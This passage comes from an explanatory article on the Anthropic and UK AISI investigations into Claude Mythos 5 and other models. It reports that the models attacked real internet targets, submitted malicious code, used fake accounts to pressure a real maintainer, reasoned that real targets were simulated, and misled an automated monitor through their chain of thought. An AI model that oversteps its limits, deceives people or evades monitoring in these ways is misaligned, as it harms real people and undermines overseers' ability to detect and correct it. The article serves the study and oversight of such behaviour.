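| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never used its original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's scope | Stopped in 90% if the reminder came last, 40% if three turns earlier |
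| Internal model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing an established business | Went ahead in 67%, compared with 69% unedited |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Went ahead in 23%, nearly always only reading |

The first row reflects worst on Mythos 5. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, making it doubt this should have made it more hesitant, but its behaviour stayed the same even though its text changed. The second row shows that its view of the situation still mattered, since an unambiguous statement did stop the original plan. The two results fit a form of recklessness in which the model stops only when it is nearly certain of harm.

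For Opus 4.7, evidence about permission made a difference, but evidence that the company was real did not, as expected, since the model had already written that the company was real. This supports the model's stated reason, that it considered the target part of the exercise, even though it was a bad reason.

The internal model's result undermined the most hopeful part of the July account. The newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company, but in reruns from that moment it usually carried on. If every later stretch of ten actions offered the same independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 200 actions would be

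1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68 per cent.

If the decisions were strongly correlated, the chance might stay near 5.5 per cent however long the run lasted. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. It found that if the instructions offered a way to quit without a penalty, which the exercise itself did not, the model abandoned the task every time, within four turns of losing its original target.

The model's own earlier activity also seems to influence its behaviour. Three turns of activity cut the scope reminder's effect by more than half. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also affected how the models understood new evidence. It makes the reruns harder to interpret, because most of them start after the model has already misbehaved, and some of the later misbehaviour may just continue the pattern.

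### What the activations added

Anthropic searched the activations from the Mythos 5 run for doubts that did not appear in the text. It used an NLA, which can invent details, and the template lens, which scores activations against single words.

In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. The model referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19 per cent) the NLA's explanation contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text already raised the question of whether the environment was real, because the NLA's explanation could have drawn on that text.

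The readouts are weak evidence of hidden doubt. The first difference is small, and the 19 per cent has no comparable baseline, such as the rate in a run where everything really was simulated. One NLA explanation described a payment page as "real", which could mean that the model doubted the simulation or only that a convincing page had loaded.

The NLA also described some answers to the follow-up questions as rationalisations. The standard for counting an answer was that at least ten of its tokens were described this way in at least three of five repeated readings, and 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4 per cent, met it. Anthropic notes that this may be harmless, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text. Ten of the 210 answers in which the internal model found reasons to continue met the standard. As a control,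 the answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable signal.

### Which evidence changed the conclusion

The out-of-context judgements, the questions and the reruns all count against the July explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour. The model could recognise evidence of a real internet, its statements varied with things other than evidence, and raising its doubts did not restrain it. The activation results also count against that explanation, but they are too weak to have changed the conclusion by themselves. Their most direct conflict is with the chain of thought, and that conflict is the least certain finding.

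Anthropic says it still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising, given that trusting a chain of thought had led to a correction. Anthropic's stronger arguments come from comparing the same model under different conditions, and elsewhere it says it has the most confidence in such comparisons. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence and what it means for a model to hold a belief.

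Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic later ran the monitor over the transcript, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it took the claim of a simulation as evidence that nobody was at risk. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. In the internal model's case, the chain of thought helped, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm. Investigators therefore can't adopt a general rule of believing the reasoning or discarding it. The search of 481 million transcripts relied on Claude as a reviewer, so it could have missed incidents for the same reason, though it did find the Mythos 5 run.

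### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident in AISI's own tests, in which its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. AISI had intentionally provided internet access and switched off some safety filters, so this time a misconfiguration can't explain any mistaken belief that the environment was sealed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent).

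In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the code was not accepted, that AISI has found no resulting harm, and that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that compaction produced just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

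With about four edits, the model wrote more than half the time that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear line stopped Mythos 5's original plan. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while AISI put the evidence in a summary that still contained contrary statements, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's own scope reminder had much less effect after three turns.

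Six of the seven models in AISI's comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5, for example, argued that the maintainer must be a planted AI agent because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated, and they treat this one-sidedness as evidence of motivated reasoning. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer was real. Any argument that he was simulated had to contain a mistake,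 while a model that gave the right answer had less need of bad arguments. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, which is stronger evidence because a simple lack of ability would not explain it.

### Where the two investigations differ

Both organisations think the model's drive to complete the task distorts how it weighs evidence. They had discussed their findings with each other, so they did not reach this conclusion fully independently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated.

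Anthropic's September analysis contains the evidence that training contributed. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. It compared the released model with a version that had the same early training but then received more exercises of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. Anthropic still found no single root cause.

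AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios and found a large drop in attacks among Claude models released after Mythos 5. But those models also wrote that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising tests. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's comparison, which also used simulated scenarios, unless the extra exercises had no effect on test awareness.

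The rates themselves depend heavily on the test:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, and its automated auditor tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 has the worst result in both columns, but neither column shows how often any of these models would take such actions in ordinary use.

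### What each investigator could test

The methods require different kinds of access:

| Test | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the actions and their order | The log |
| Compare stated beliefs with the evidence | The raw chain of thought |
| Judge tool results out of context | The results, and access to the same model |
| Resample from the same point | The exact context, including any hidden reasoning, and the ability to run the model from there |
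| Read the activations | The weights and the exact tokens |
| Look for causes in training | Training records and earlier versions of the model |

Anthropic had all of this. AISI had the full chains of thought and could run the models without their usual safeguards, so it could edit a summary and count the results. It lacked information about training and acknowledges that its explanation in terms of training is indirect. It also relied heavily on what the models wrote and answered, which it could not verify.

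An investigator with only a log and a reasoning summary, which is roughly the evidence behind the July account, could have established that Mythos 5 published the package and described the internet as simulated. They could not have discovered that doubts about the simulation left the model's behaviour unchanged, or that the internal model's decision to stop was rare. The attacked organisations had even less evidence. The two that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, and their records could at most have shown what arrived at their systems.

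METR's review is meant to be a check by someone who neither built the models nor ran the tests. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was also giving METR its transcripts. The analyses published by then came from Anthropic, writing about its own models, and AISI, writing about an incident in its own test.

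Anthropic has released the transcript of its Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can judge the reasoning in actions 81 and 82. Outsiders can also show the tool results to another model and ask whether they look real. They would need to run Mythos 5 itself from the same point in the transcript to check how often it would have gone ahead.
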